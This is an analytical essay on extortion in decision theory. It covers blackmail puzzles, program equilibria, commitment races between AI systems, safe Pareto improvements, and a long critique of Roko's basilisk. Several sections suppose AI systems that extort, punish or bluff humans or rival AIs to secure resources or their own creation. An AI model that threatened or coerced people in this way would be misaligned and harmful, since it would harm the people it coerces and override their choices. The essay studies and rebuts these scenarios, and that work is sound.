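- refuse: 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,000

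Termites are equally likely under both policies. The homeowner who pays also loses $1,000 every time her house is sound.

The losses are larger in the original version, by Soares and Fallenstein. A trading system assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher sends it a similar message asking for $100 million. An EDT system would pay the researcher whenever there was no scandal, which raises its expected loss from $0.6 million to $100.2 million.

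CDT and FDT homeowners both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT homeowner thinks she would still have received the letter and had termites, so the predictor would have been wrong. The FDT homeowner thinks the letter would never have come, because her reasoning affects whether the predictor sends it but not whether she has termites.

An EDT homeowner will pay even if she notices her own inclinations before she chooses and understands perfectly how she makes decisions. She would refuse if she became updateless, because before any letter arrives, being someone who refuses is not evidence about whether she has termites.

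| | Mechanical blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pay | Refuse |
| EDT | Pay | Pay |
| FDT, if the predictor is accurate enough | Refuse | Refuse |

### When both sides have a policy

The FDT victim refuses to pay for the same reason that the FDT owner punishes. Each accepts a loss because being someone who would accept it makes the loss unlikely. But when the owner threatens the thief, the thief has to decide whether to give in. If the thief also follows FDT, he will ask whether letting threats influence him leaves him better off.

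A threat is worth making only if it can affect the target's choice. The owner therefore doesn't punish a thief if she can tell that he would steal no matter what she did, which gives him a reason to become that kind of thief.

In the theft game, he gains 1,000 from an unpunished theft and ends up at −2,000 if she punishes him. Let s be the probability that she would spare a thief she knew she couldn't deter. A policy of stealing regardless is worth

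1,000 × s − 2,000 × (1 − s) = 3,000s − 2,000

to him, which is better than staying away if s is above two thirds. She can reply by punishing even thieves she can't deter, so that nobody gains by becoming one.

| | Thief avoids owners who would punish | Thief steals regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Owner punishes every theft | both 0 | owner −1,100, thief −2,000 |
| Owner spares every thief | owner −1,000, thief +1,000 | owner −1,000, thief +1,000 |

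As in the original theft game, two pairs of strategies are stable. In one, the owner punishes every theft and the thief avoids owners who would punish. In the other, she spares every thief and he steals regardless. If each holds out for the outcome they prefer, he steals, she punishes, and both end up worse off than under either stable pair.

Functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't settle whether the owner or the target should give way. To apply it, each needs to know how the other's policy depends on their own, but each is trying to make the other adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares list resistance to extortion among FDT's advantages, but the blackmailer in their example predicts what her victim will do and adjusts, with no policy of her own to hold to. Gauthier's later theory avoids the conflict by ruling out one-off threats, which leaves the owner unprotected.

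### Deterrence and extortion

Most people would want the thief to give in to the owner's threat and the blackmail victim to resist the blackmailer's, because deterrence prevents a wrong while extortion takes something the threatener has no claim to. The question is whether an agent that cares only about its own payoffs has any reason to treat the two threats differently.

The structure of the two threats doesn't distinguish the owner's from the thief's. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, extortion is hard to separate from trade and from legitimate threats such as criminal prosecution. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes extortion as a sequence of moves. The extorter either leaves things at their default or makes a threat. If threatened, the victim resists or surrenders, and if the victim resists, the extorter decides whether to carry out the threat. Both the owner and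 the thief fit this description, so any distinction between them has to come from how one chooses the default.

Philosophers who study coercion disagree about that choice. According to *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout, Nozick took what normally happens as the baseline. On his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off for acting a certain way than people usually are for acting that way. Harry Frankfurt objected that what is normal can change. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a worse offer. Frankfurt proposed using what the person would have without the proposer's contribution as the baseline instead. Without the merchant, the customers would have no goods, so even the higher price is an offer.

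Nozick's baseline gives odd results for thefts and rackets. The owner's plan to prosecute a burglar is a threat if nobody in town prosecutes burglars, but not if everybody does, because prosecution is then the normal consequence of burglary. If gangs routinely smash the windows of shops that don't pay them, a gang that proposes to leave a shop alone for a fee seems to be making an offer. Frankfurt's baseline classes the gang's proposal as a threat, because without the gang the windows would be safe. But it also classes the owner's punishment as a threat, because without her response the thief would keep the money unpunished. It separates threats from offers but doesn't help the thief decide which threats to respect.

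A baseline designed for strategic reasoning is what the threatener would have done without any hope of influencing the target. The blackmailer would not have started her program, so the victim should refuse. The merchant would have kept his goods, so a customer who wants them should pay. The driver in Parfit's desert story would have driven on, so the hitchhiker should pay him. The baseline also distinguishes a neighbour who wants $10 to turn down music he enjoys loud from one who turned his music up to collect the $10. It works well because it tracks whether a refusal would make the harm go away.

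In the one-off theft case, however, this test groups the owner with the blackmailer. If she had no hope of influencing the thief, she would save her 100 and spare him, so by this standard he should ignore her threat. He should respect the threat of an owner who would punish him for pleasure, or who expects prison to keep him away from her house in future. A blackmailer can also game the test by learning to enjoy ruining people. She would then carry out her threats even with no hope of influencing her victims, so they would have to take her seriously.

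Another baseline is what each party is entitled to. The owner is entitled to her belongings and the thief isn't, so her threat protects the default, while the blackmailer is trying to shift it. This gives the verdicts most people want, but it relies on a moral judgement about property that a thief who cares only about money has no reason to share.

He might still have a reason to act on it. If owners and thieves all expect that owners will defend their property and that thieves will respect this, they are in the stable pair where nobody steals and nobody has to punish. A thief who ignored the convention would end up at −2,000. *Extortion and trade negotiations* similarly argues that a known default matters more than exactly the right one, since people can adjust their expectations to it. But an unjust default could be just as stable. If everyone expects shopkeepers to pay the gang, a shopkeeper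 who refuses may get his windows broken. And when people disagree about the default, each can sincerely see the other as the extorter, as an employer and a striking union often do.

A moral principle separates deterrence from extortion. Decision theory alone gives the target a different distinction, between threats that people would stop making if he were known to ignore them and threats they would make anyway.

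### Programs that read each other

The owner and the thief have to guess each other's policies, but computer programs might be able to read each other's. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the text of the other players' programs and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one.

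In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate, while a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most the payoff from mutual defection. If the programs couldn't read each other's code, ordinary game theory predicts that both players would defect. Each player's choice of program causes the other program's response, so CDT players would be willing to submit these programs without any acausal reasoning.

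Tennenholtz generalised the idea in a folk theorem, proving that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players could reach by acting independently, with or without randomising, as long as each gets at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the equilibrium, every player submits the same program, which names an agreed outcome and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, each program plays its part in the agreed outcome. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to the minimax payoff.

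Threats written into these programs are certain to be carried out, because a program runs as written. This solves the robbed owner's credibility problem, but it doesn't determine which threats the players will write. In the theft game, the thief can hold the owner to −1,000 by stealing, and she can hold him to 0 by punishing any theft. The theorem therefore allows equilibria with any frequency of unpunished theft, from never to always.

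*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives an even starker example. Two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. A player who always fights gets at least 2, so no equilibrium can give anyone less. With commitment devices that let the players draw a joint lottery, they can give each player an equal chance of being the only one to fight, for an average of 5 each. But they can also agree that one of them wins 80 per cent of the time, which gives that player an average of 8 and the other 2. The disadvantaged player gets no more than if both always fought, but can't do better by changing devices.

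Without a joint lottery, the best equal split would be only about 3.1 each, because players who randomise separately sometimes both fight or both relinquish.

Conditional commitments also need careful wording. Kalai and colleagues describe two shops that both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. The researchers avoid this circularity by making each commitment device respond to the opponent's device rather than to the action that device chooses.

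The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because if two players write it slightly differently, their programs defect against each other (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) addresses this with programs that try to prove things about each other. One such program cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise.

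Two of these programs will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, provided that they can search for long enough proofs. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

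Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find in practice. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simpler program that simulates its opponent instead. It cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise runs the simulation and copies what the simulated opponent does. Two such programs simulate each other in turn until one of the simulations cooperates without starting another, and each program above it then copies that cooperation.

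Punishment becomes harder with three players. If one player's program simulates a second player and the simulation defects, the second player may only have been punishing the third, so the result doesn't show whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that each can reconstruct an imaginary repeated game and identify who defected first. They also prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

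Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, made the proof-based approach more rigorous by formalising it in the proof checker Lean. They also modelled programs that have only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable. But transparency also makes it easier to tell who would give in to a threat, so it doesn't necessarily help the target of one.

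### Commitment races

When many outcomes are stable, a player who commits first can choose among them. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who choose purely by expected consequences are both bullies and cowards. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats however those threats arose. When two such agents meet, each therefore wants to commit before considering the other's commitments.

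An agent is "first" in this race if it commits before it learns what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier in time. The thief could win by deciding to steal no matter what, before he considers whether the owner would punish him. The owner could win by deciding to punish no matter what, before she considers whether he can be deterred. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo sees a strong incentive to do it early. The incentive is stronger if other agents can predict one's thoughts, because bluffing won't work.

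Committing early also means committing with less information. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to resist bullying and punish it heavily, but use different standards of fairness. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

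This could lead to war. Suppose two systems, A and B, are dividing 100 units of some resource, but A can't use more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives B twice as much as A, because B could hope for 100 and A for only 50, so A gets about 33 and B about 67. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to about 117, and each thinks it is asking for no more than its fair share and resisting a bully.

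Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent system may not see this coming, because the pressure to commit early applies before it has had time to become wise. Human beings seldom get into such trouble because they find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that it wasn't possible to make the resolution binding. In the essay, Kokotajlo doesn't claim to be certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, or estimate how often they would end in disaster.

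### Proposed remedies

A target can resist unfair demands without always refusing them. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, the target thinks 50 each is fair, and the other agent demands 60. If the target accepts with 80 per cent probability and otherwise both get nothing, the other agent expects 0.8 × 60 = 48, less than the 50 it would get by asking for an equal split. The target expects 0.8 × 40 = 32, more than the nothing it would get by always refusing. An agent that knows about this policy has no reason to demand more than 50.

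A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggested that smart agents would solve the problem with a policy of this kind. The agenda's author replied that the other agent may have committed to its demand before learning of the policy, when it expected the target to behave differently. The policy would then come too late to discourage the demand. The author also doubted that FDT, as usually defined, requires never giving in. Mechanical blackmail supports that doubt, since an FDT victim pays if the blackmailer makes mistakes often enough.

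The agenda proposes research on ways to make failed bargaining less destructive. Its example is two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. One such way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on a fair division first.

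One such change is a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI system owns a factory that an extorter might threaten to burn down. The system comes to care about a worthless model factory as well, and it gives in to threats against the model as readily as to threats against the real factory. If the extorter finds the model slightly easier to burn, she will threaten the model instead, and if the system refuses to pay, only the model burns. Burning the model must still be nearly as hard for her as burning the real factory, or she will make more threats than before.

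Another approach is renegotiation. Each system keeps its original demand but adds a clause that applies only if the other has one too. If their demands lead to conflict, both propose less destructive outcomes, and they adopt one if their proposals match. Two systems that had each demanded 60 per cent could avoid a war this way without first lowering their demands.

If these arrangements make conflict less harmful, agents may demand more, just as insured drivers may take more risks. Others will then refuse to take part unless they can see that the demands haven't gone up. Surrogate goals may also work only if agents adopt them before making other commitments, so a hasty commitment could rule them out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) showed in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that deciding whether an improvement based on commitments that others can verify afterwards exists is computationally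 hard in some settings, though efficient algorithms exist in others. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, sets out a plan for testing whether current AI models reason in ways that would rule out such improvements.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued for a more radical remedy, in which an agent resists acausal influence by not simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment. A threat can't sway someone who hasn't yet considered the person making it. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and narrowed the claim to say that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster. An agent that uses this remedy can also still be punished. A thief who commits to stealing before he thinks about the owner is safe from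 her influence, but if she has committed to punishing every theft, his payoff is −2,000.

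## Roko's basilisk as a test case

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not do enough to help create it. He meant this as an objection to building such a system. His post combined acausal decision theory with Yudkowsky's proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at, and he thought the combination would be disastrous.

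LessWrong's wiki describes that proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, as a hypothetical algorithm that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Roko reasoned that such a system would try to hasten its own creation. More than 150,000 people die every day, as RationalWiki's critical article *Roko's basilisk* points out, and the system might have saved many of them. If fear of punishment made people give more money, the system would arrive sooner, so it "may have precommitted" to punish everyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival and gave less than all their disposable income. People who had never considered the matter would be safe, while those who had followed Roko's argument would be in most danger because they were best placed to predict the system. Roko called this unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

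Roko concluded that designers should give an AI a goal that couldn't lead it to threaten the people trying to help. He suggested that donors who were already frightened buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to donating any winnings. If every quantum possibility happens in some branch of the universe, one version of the buyer wins and donates the money. Many retellings reverse the argument and present it as a reason to fund AI research.

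Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, deleted the post within hours and banned the subject until October 2015. In an angry comment, he wrote that the post "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things", though he doubted that anyone knew enough to give them such a motive. He later said he had never believed Roko's scenario, but had feared that some unknown variant might work and thought spreading it would benefit no one. He also called removing the post "a huge mistake". Outsiders inferred from the ban that he and his readers accepted the argument. *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" in 2014 and reported that at least some LessWrong members believed everything it required. According to LessWrong's wiki, such reports cite no evidence except the moderation itself. In a 2016 survey of about 1,600 self-selected readers,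 79 per cent had never felt any anxiety about the basilisk, and 12 per cent had felt some only because they worried about everything. Yudkowsky's first comment sounds more alarmed than his later explanations, but he did not say in any of them that a friendly AI would punish people for not helping it.

### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's wiki reduces the argument to two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice, who lives first, is certain that Bob will exist later and knows his source code. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't.

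To give the example the same figures as the one-off theft case, suppose the money is worth 1,000 to Bob and punishing Alice would cost him 100. He is the punisher and she is the offender, although her only offence is keeping her own money. Bob's payoffs are:

| | Alice leaves the money | Alice keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob would punish her for keeping it | 1,000 | −100 |
| Bob would let it go | 1,000 | 0 |

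If Bob follows causal decision theory (CDT), he doesn't punish Alice for keeping the money. Punishing her would cost him 100 and couldn't bring him the money, because she made her choice before he existed. She can see in his code that he won't punish her, so she keeps the money. A Bob who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and already knows what she did wouldn't punish her either.

Unlike the CDT owner, who could sign a contract before the thief predicted her response, Bob can't do anything before Alice chooses. He also has no causal reason to rewrite himself later, because Alice based her prediction on his original code, as in Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case.

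Bob's programmers could make him a punisher from the start. They would have a causal reason to do so if they wanted Alice's money and she could read the code in advance. In Roko's scenario, however, the threat is against the people who might build and fund the system. Yudkowsky said that if he expected a particular design to torture people, he "would just build a different AI instead".

If Bob follows functional decision theory (FDT), he treats Alice's prediction as depending on the same function he is now computing. He also has to set aside his knowledge of what she did, as the robbed owner does when she punishes the thief. Let p be the probability that Alice leaves the money if he would punish her for keeping it, and q the probability that she leaves it if he would let it go. His policies are worth:

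- punish: 1,000p − 100(1 − p)
- let it go: 1,000q

If Alice reads him perfectly and gives in only to real threats, then p = 1 and q = 0. A policy of punishing brings Bob 1,000, and he never has to punish her. If she is less reliable, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the policy is still worth 890, compared with 100 for not punishing. But if p and q are equal, the policy brings in no extra money, and Bob loses 100 whenever she keeps hers.

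Even an FDT Bob might not punish anyone if he has the wrong prior. Suppose his designers train him on historical records, so that he is certain from the start who gave money and who didn't. His prior then contains no possibility in which his policy affects those gifts, so he has no reason to punish, like the robot that starts out certain of the burglary.

So Bob has a reason to punish only if:

- Alice predicts accurately whether he would punish her;
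- her choice responds to that prediction;
- his decision to punish is tied to her prediction, so that he couldn't get the same money by bluffing;
- his values allow him to punish her.

### Predicting a mind that doesn't exist

Real people don't have the source code of a future superintelligence. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a guide for anxious readers, argues that making a specific conditional deal with an AI would require simulating it in great detail, and that vaguely imagining a powerful machine isn't enough.

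Perhaps a detailed simulation isn't necessary. Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that distant civilisations could reach agreements more easily by writing arguments or proofs about each other. Alice might likewise predict Bob from general principles, much as a person can predict that a strong chess program will win without knowing its moves. This seems the best reply to the objection that human brains are too small. A reviewer of Critch's essay agrees that acausal trade would mostly use abstract reasoning, but doubts that proofs are the right model, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the known results far beyond toy versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

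General principles also don't settle whether Bob would punish people for old choices, which is what Alice most needs to know. She might infer from them that he will want energy and computing power. But whether he would spend any of it on punishment depends on his decision theory, his prior and his values, and reasonable people disagree about what a rational agent would do in his place. Assuming that he will punish would make her prediction circular.

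Bob must also work out whether his policy could have influenced Alice, because punishing her gains him nothing if she would have kept the money whatever he did. That may be feasible for people who are still alive when he arrives and have left good records. RationalWiki's article objects that most of the necessary information no longer exists for someone long dead. Bob would also be able to punish only a copy of that person, so the threat would be weaker for anyone who doesn't regard a copy's suffering as their own.

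### Why Bob would rather bluff

Even if Alice understood Bob fairly well, he would do best if she believed his threat and he never had to carry it out. Yudkowsky compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates, expecting cooperation in return. For Bob, defecting means letting Alice believe he will torture her and then not spending the resources to do it. Unless she can tell whether he is bluffing, he gets the same money either way.

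Punishment might use so little of a superintelligence's resources that saving them hardly matters. Suppose punishing one person uses resources worth a billionth of one gift. A policy of punishing then makes up for the resources it uses if it produces just one extra gift for every billion people the system has to punish. With such figures, the objection that punishment wastes resources isn't enough.

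The extra gift still has to come from someone who gives because the system really would punish, and who would not have given if it were bluffing. People who fear the basilisk generally learned about it from Roko's post or a retelling, and they would have read the same words whatever any future system was going to do. For them, p and q are equal, so any punishment, however small, uses more resources than it brings in.

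Roko's post depended only very weakly on what such a system would actually do. He wrote it after thinking about that question, but he could easily have reasoned badly, and most of the LessWrong users who examined his argument rejected it. Punishing would benefit the system only if the post would have been less frightening, or less widely read, had the system been going to show mercy.

Yudkowsky allowed that two AI systems with very strong knowledge of each other might overcome the difficulty and cooperate with confidence in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain from becoming easier for the other to read. The target of a threat gains nothing from reading the blackmailer well, because the better she can verify that he would carry out the threat, the more reason he has to do so. It would be strange for her to put great effort into verifying it.

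### Refusing to pay

Alice could also predict Bob perfectly and ignore him. In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky said there was an obvious equilibrium in which people accept every mutually beneficial acausal trade and ignore all acausal blackmail. If Alice's policy is to keep the money whatever Bob would do, then p and q are both zero. If Bob knows this, he loses 100 by punishing her and gains nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same reason for refusing their mechanical blackmailer.

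Yudkowsky also suggested that a friendly AI could cancel out whatever a blackmailer gained when people gave in to a threat, which would give blackmailers less reason to make threats. This would protect people only if such an AI existed and was powerful enough to do it.

Nobody has proved that refusal is always the right policy. Yudkowsky called the equilibrium obvious but admitted that his theory wasn't developed enough to prove it, and LessWrong's wiki says that no one has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. As with mechanical blackmail, refusing is the better policy only if the threatener is accurate enough, and the required accuracy rises with the threatened harm. A defender of the basilisk could therefore argue that Alice should give in, because the threatened harm is enormous and she can't be sure enough of Bob's accuracy.

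If that argument worked, it would also work for any imaginary threat of a large enough harm. Unlike the mechanical blackmailer's victim, who faces a real program, Alice has only a scenario that somebody made up. The size of the harm matters only if she has a reason to think that keeping her money makes the harm more likely than handing it over does.

Anxiety about the basilisk doesn't provide that reason. It also doesn't help Bob, who gains only if people contribute more than they otherwise would have. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thought that nobody invests differently because of acausal threats, since human psychology can't process them. The same commenter had met two people who hoped that a future AI would reward their efforts to create it. They had reached the idea independently of Roko's argument and were responding to an imagined reward, which Bob could also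 withhold once he had their help.

### Whether a benevolent system would do it

The AI in Roko's scenario is supposed to carry out what humanity would want on reflection. Yudkowsky thought a friendly AI of this kind would obviously never torture people for failing to help it, since torture and blackmail go against common human values. He put the probability at about zero.

Roko was imagining a much cruder kind of benevolence. If a system cared only about total welfare, and a threat brought its arrival forward by one day, it might weigh up to 150,000 lives against the suffering of some donors who gave too little. But it would have to count that suffering as a harm, far greater than the use of computing power, so the argument that punishment has almost no downside would no longer apply. The gain from each donor might also be small. Charles Stross observed that if the final system emerges from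 an AI that repeatedly improves itself, human beings will have had only an indirect part in creating it. He compared punishing them to blaming Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

An indifferent or cruel system could ignore its victims' suffering, but people would have much less reason to help build it. Anyone who took its threat seriously could try to prevent its creation instead of funding it, which would make the system less likely to exist. Roko drew this conclusion about his own scenario when he argued for a different goal. His argument is therefore a fair warning against designing systems that would punish people in this way, but it gives nobody a reason to obey such a system.

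### Already inside the simulation

Yudkowsky's objections concern whether a future system has any reason to carry out a threat. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* tries to avoid these objections by supposing that the punishment is already under way. The paper describes a person deciding whether to help create simulated people who will face the same decision and suffer terribly if they refuse. She might be one of those simulated people, in which case refusing would be dangerous for her even if no future system could gain anything by threatening her.

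The author compares two hypotheses. In the ordinary world, perhaps one person in 10,000 ever asks the question. In the other, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulations of people asking it, so almost everyone asks. Asking the question therefore seems to favour the second by about 10,000 to 1.

That figure measures only how much the evidence should change one's opinion. A prior probability of one in a billion for the simulated world would rise to about one in 100,000. The figure also depends on the disputed assumption that one should reason as if one were a random draw from all the people who exist. The author concedes in the comments that, on another view, each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is her, and the evidence may then favour neither.

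One commenter points out that a supposed simulator who believed this argument would itself fear whoever might be simulating it, and would try to please them. It would have little reason to spend time on people who died long ago, unless it feared punishment for failing to punish them. RationalWiki's article adds that even an immensely powerful AI couldn't rule out that its whole world was a test of how it would treat the people in its power.

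A person also can't tell which answer her simulator wants just from being in a simulation. The simulator might punish people who say yes to creating victims, or it might not care about the question. Without evidence about its wishes, she can't make herself safer by answering yes.

### Rival agents with opposite demands

Yudkowsky noted in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI opposed to Roko's, which might punish people for helping the basilisk. *Roko's basilisk* compares this problem to the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and believing requires little sacrifice. The objection, as Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* puts it, is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish belief in the wrong one. Roko accepted in 2020 that the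 objection applies to the basilisk.

Let h be the probability that some agent will punish Alice if she doesn't help Bob, and g the probability that some agent will punish her if she does. Suppose either punishment would cost her D, and helping would cost her k. Helping is worthwhile only if

(h − g) × D > k

If D is a billion times k, then h must exceed g by more than one in a billion. Defenders of the basilisk can fairly say that this difference is tiny and that two unknown probabilities are unlikely to match so closely. But g might just as well be larger than h, and then the enormous value of D is an equally strong reason not to help.

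The main reason to think h is larger is that an agent who wants to exist benefits when people help to create it. Roko's version is also the most famous, so people might settle on it more easily than on its rivals, though its fame is very weak evidence of which systems people will build or what those systems will want. But every project to build an advanced AI competes with others, and a system from one project might have wanted fewer people to help the rest. An agent that disliked extortion might also punish people who gave in to it, to make extortion less profitable. It is also unclear which actions would count as helping, since a donation to one project might delay another.

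Critch thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on a single threatening agent. If distant civilisations can influence one another acausally, there are probably many of them, and norms acceptable to most would matter more than any one bargain. He suspects these norms would include respecting boundaries and getting consent, which would count against extortion. The reviewer of his essay finds this plausible but far from clear, because powerful agents may have little to fear from others and might not count humans among those the norms protect.

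*Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* argues, in reply to the many-gods objection, that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for considering only one religion when they face the wager. The argument leads to several Pascals, including a Jewish, a Christian and a Muslim one. If it also applied to AI, different people could blamelessly serve different basilisks. That might excuse Alice for thinking only about Bob, but it wouldn't make Bob any more likely than his rivals, and he would gain nothing from the people serving them.

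### Extortion between AI systems

Most of these objections depend on Alice being human. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AI systems probably doesn't work, but worries about what happens once advanced AI exists. An AI in Alice's position might have Bob's source code or a proof about how he would behave. It could then tell a real threat from a bluff, and Bob could check whether its choices had responded to his policy.

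An AI Alice could still refuse, or she might avoid examining Bob closely enough to make his threat worth carrying out. But she might need to understand him for other reasons, such as trade, and that knowledge could expose her to extortion. The commenter thinks that fully understanding the danger would require solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help.
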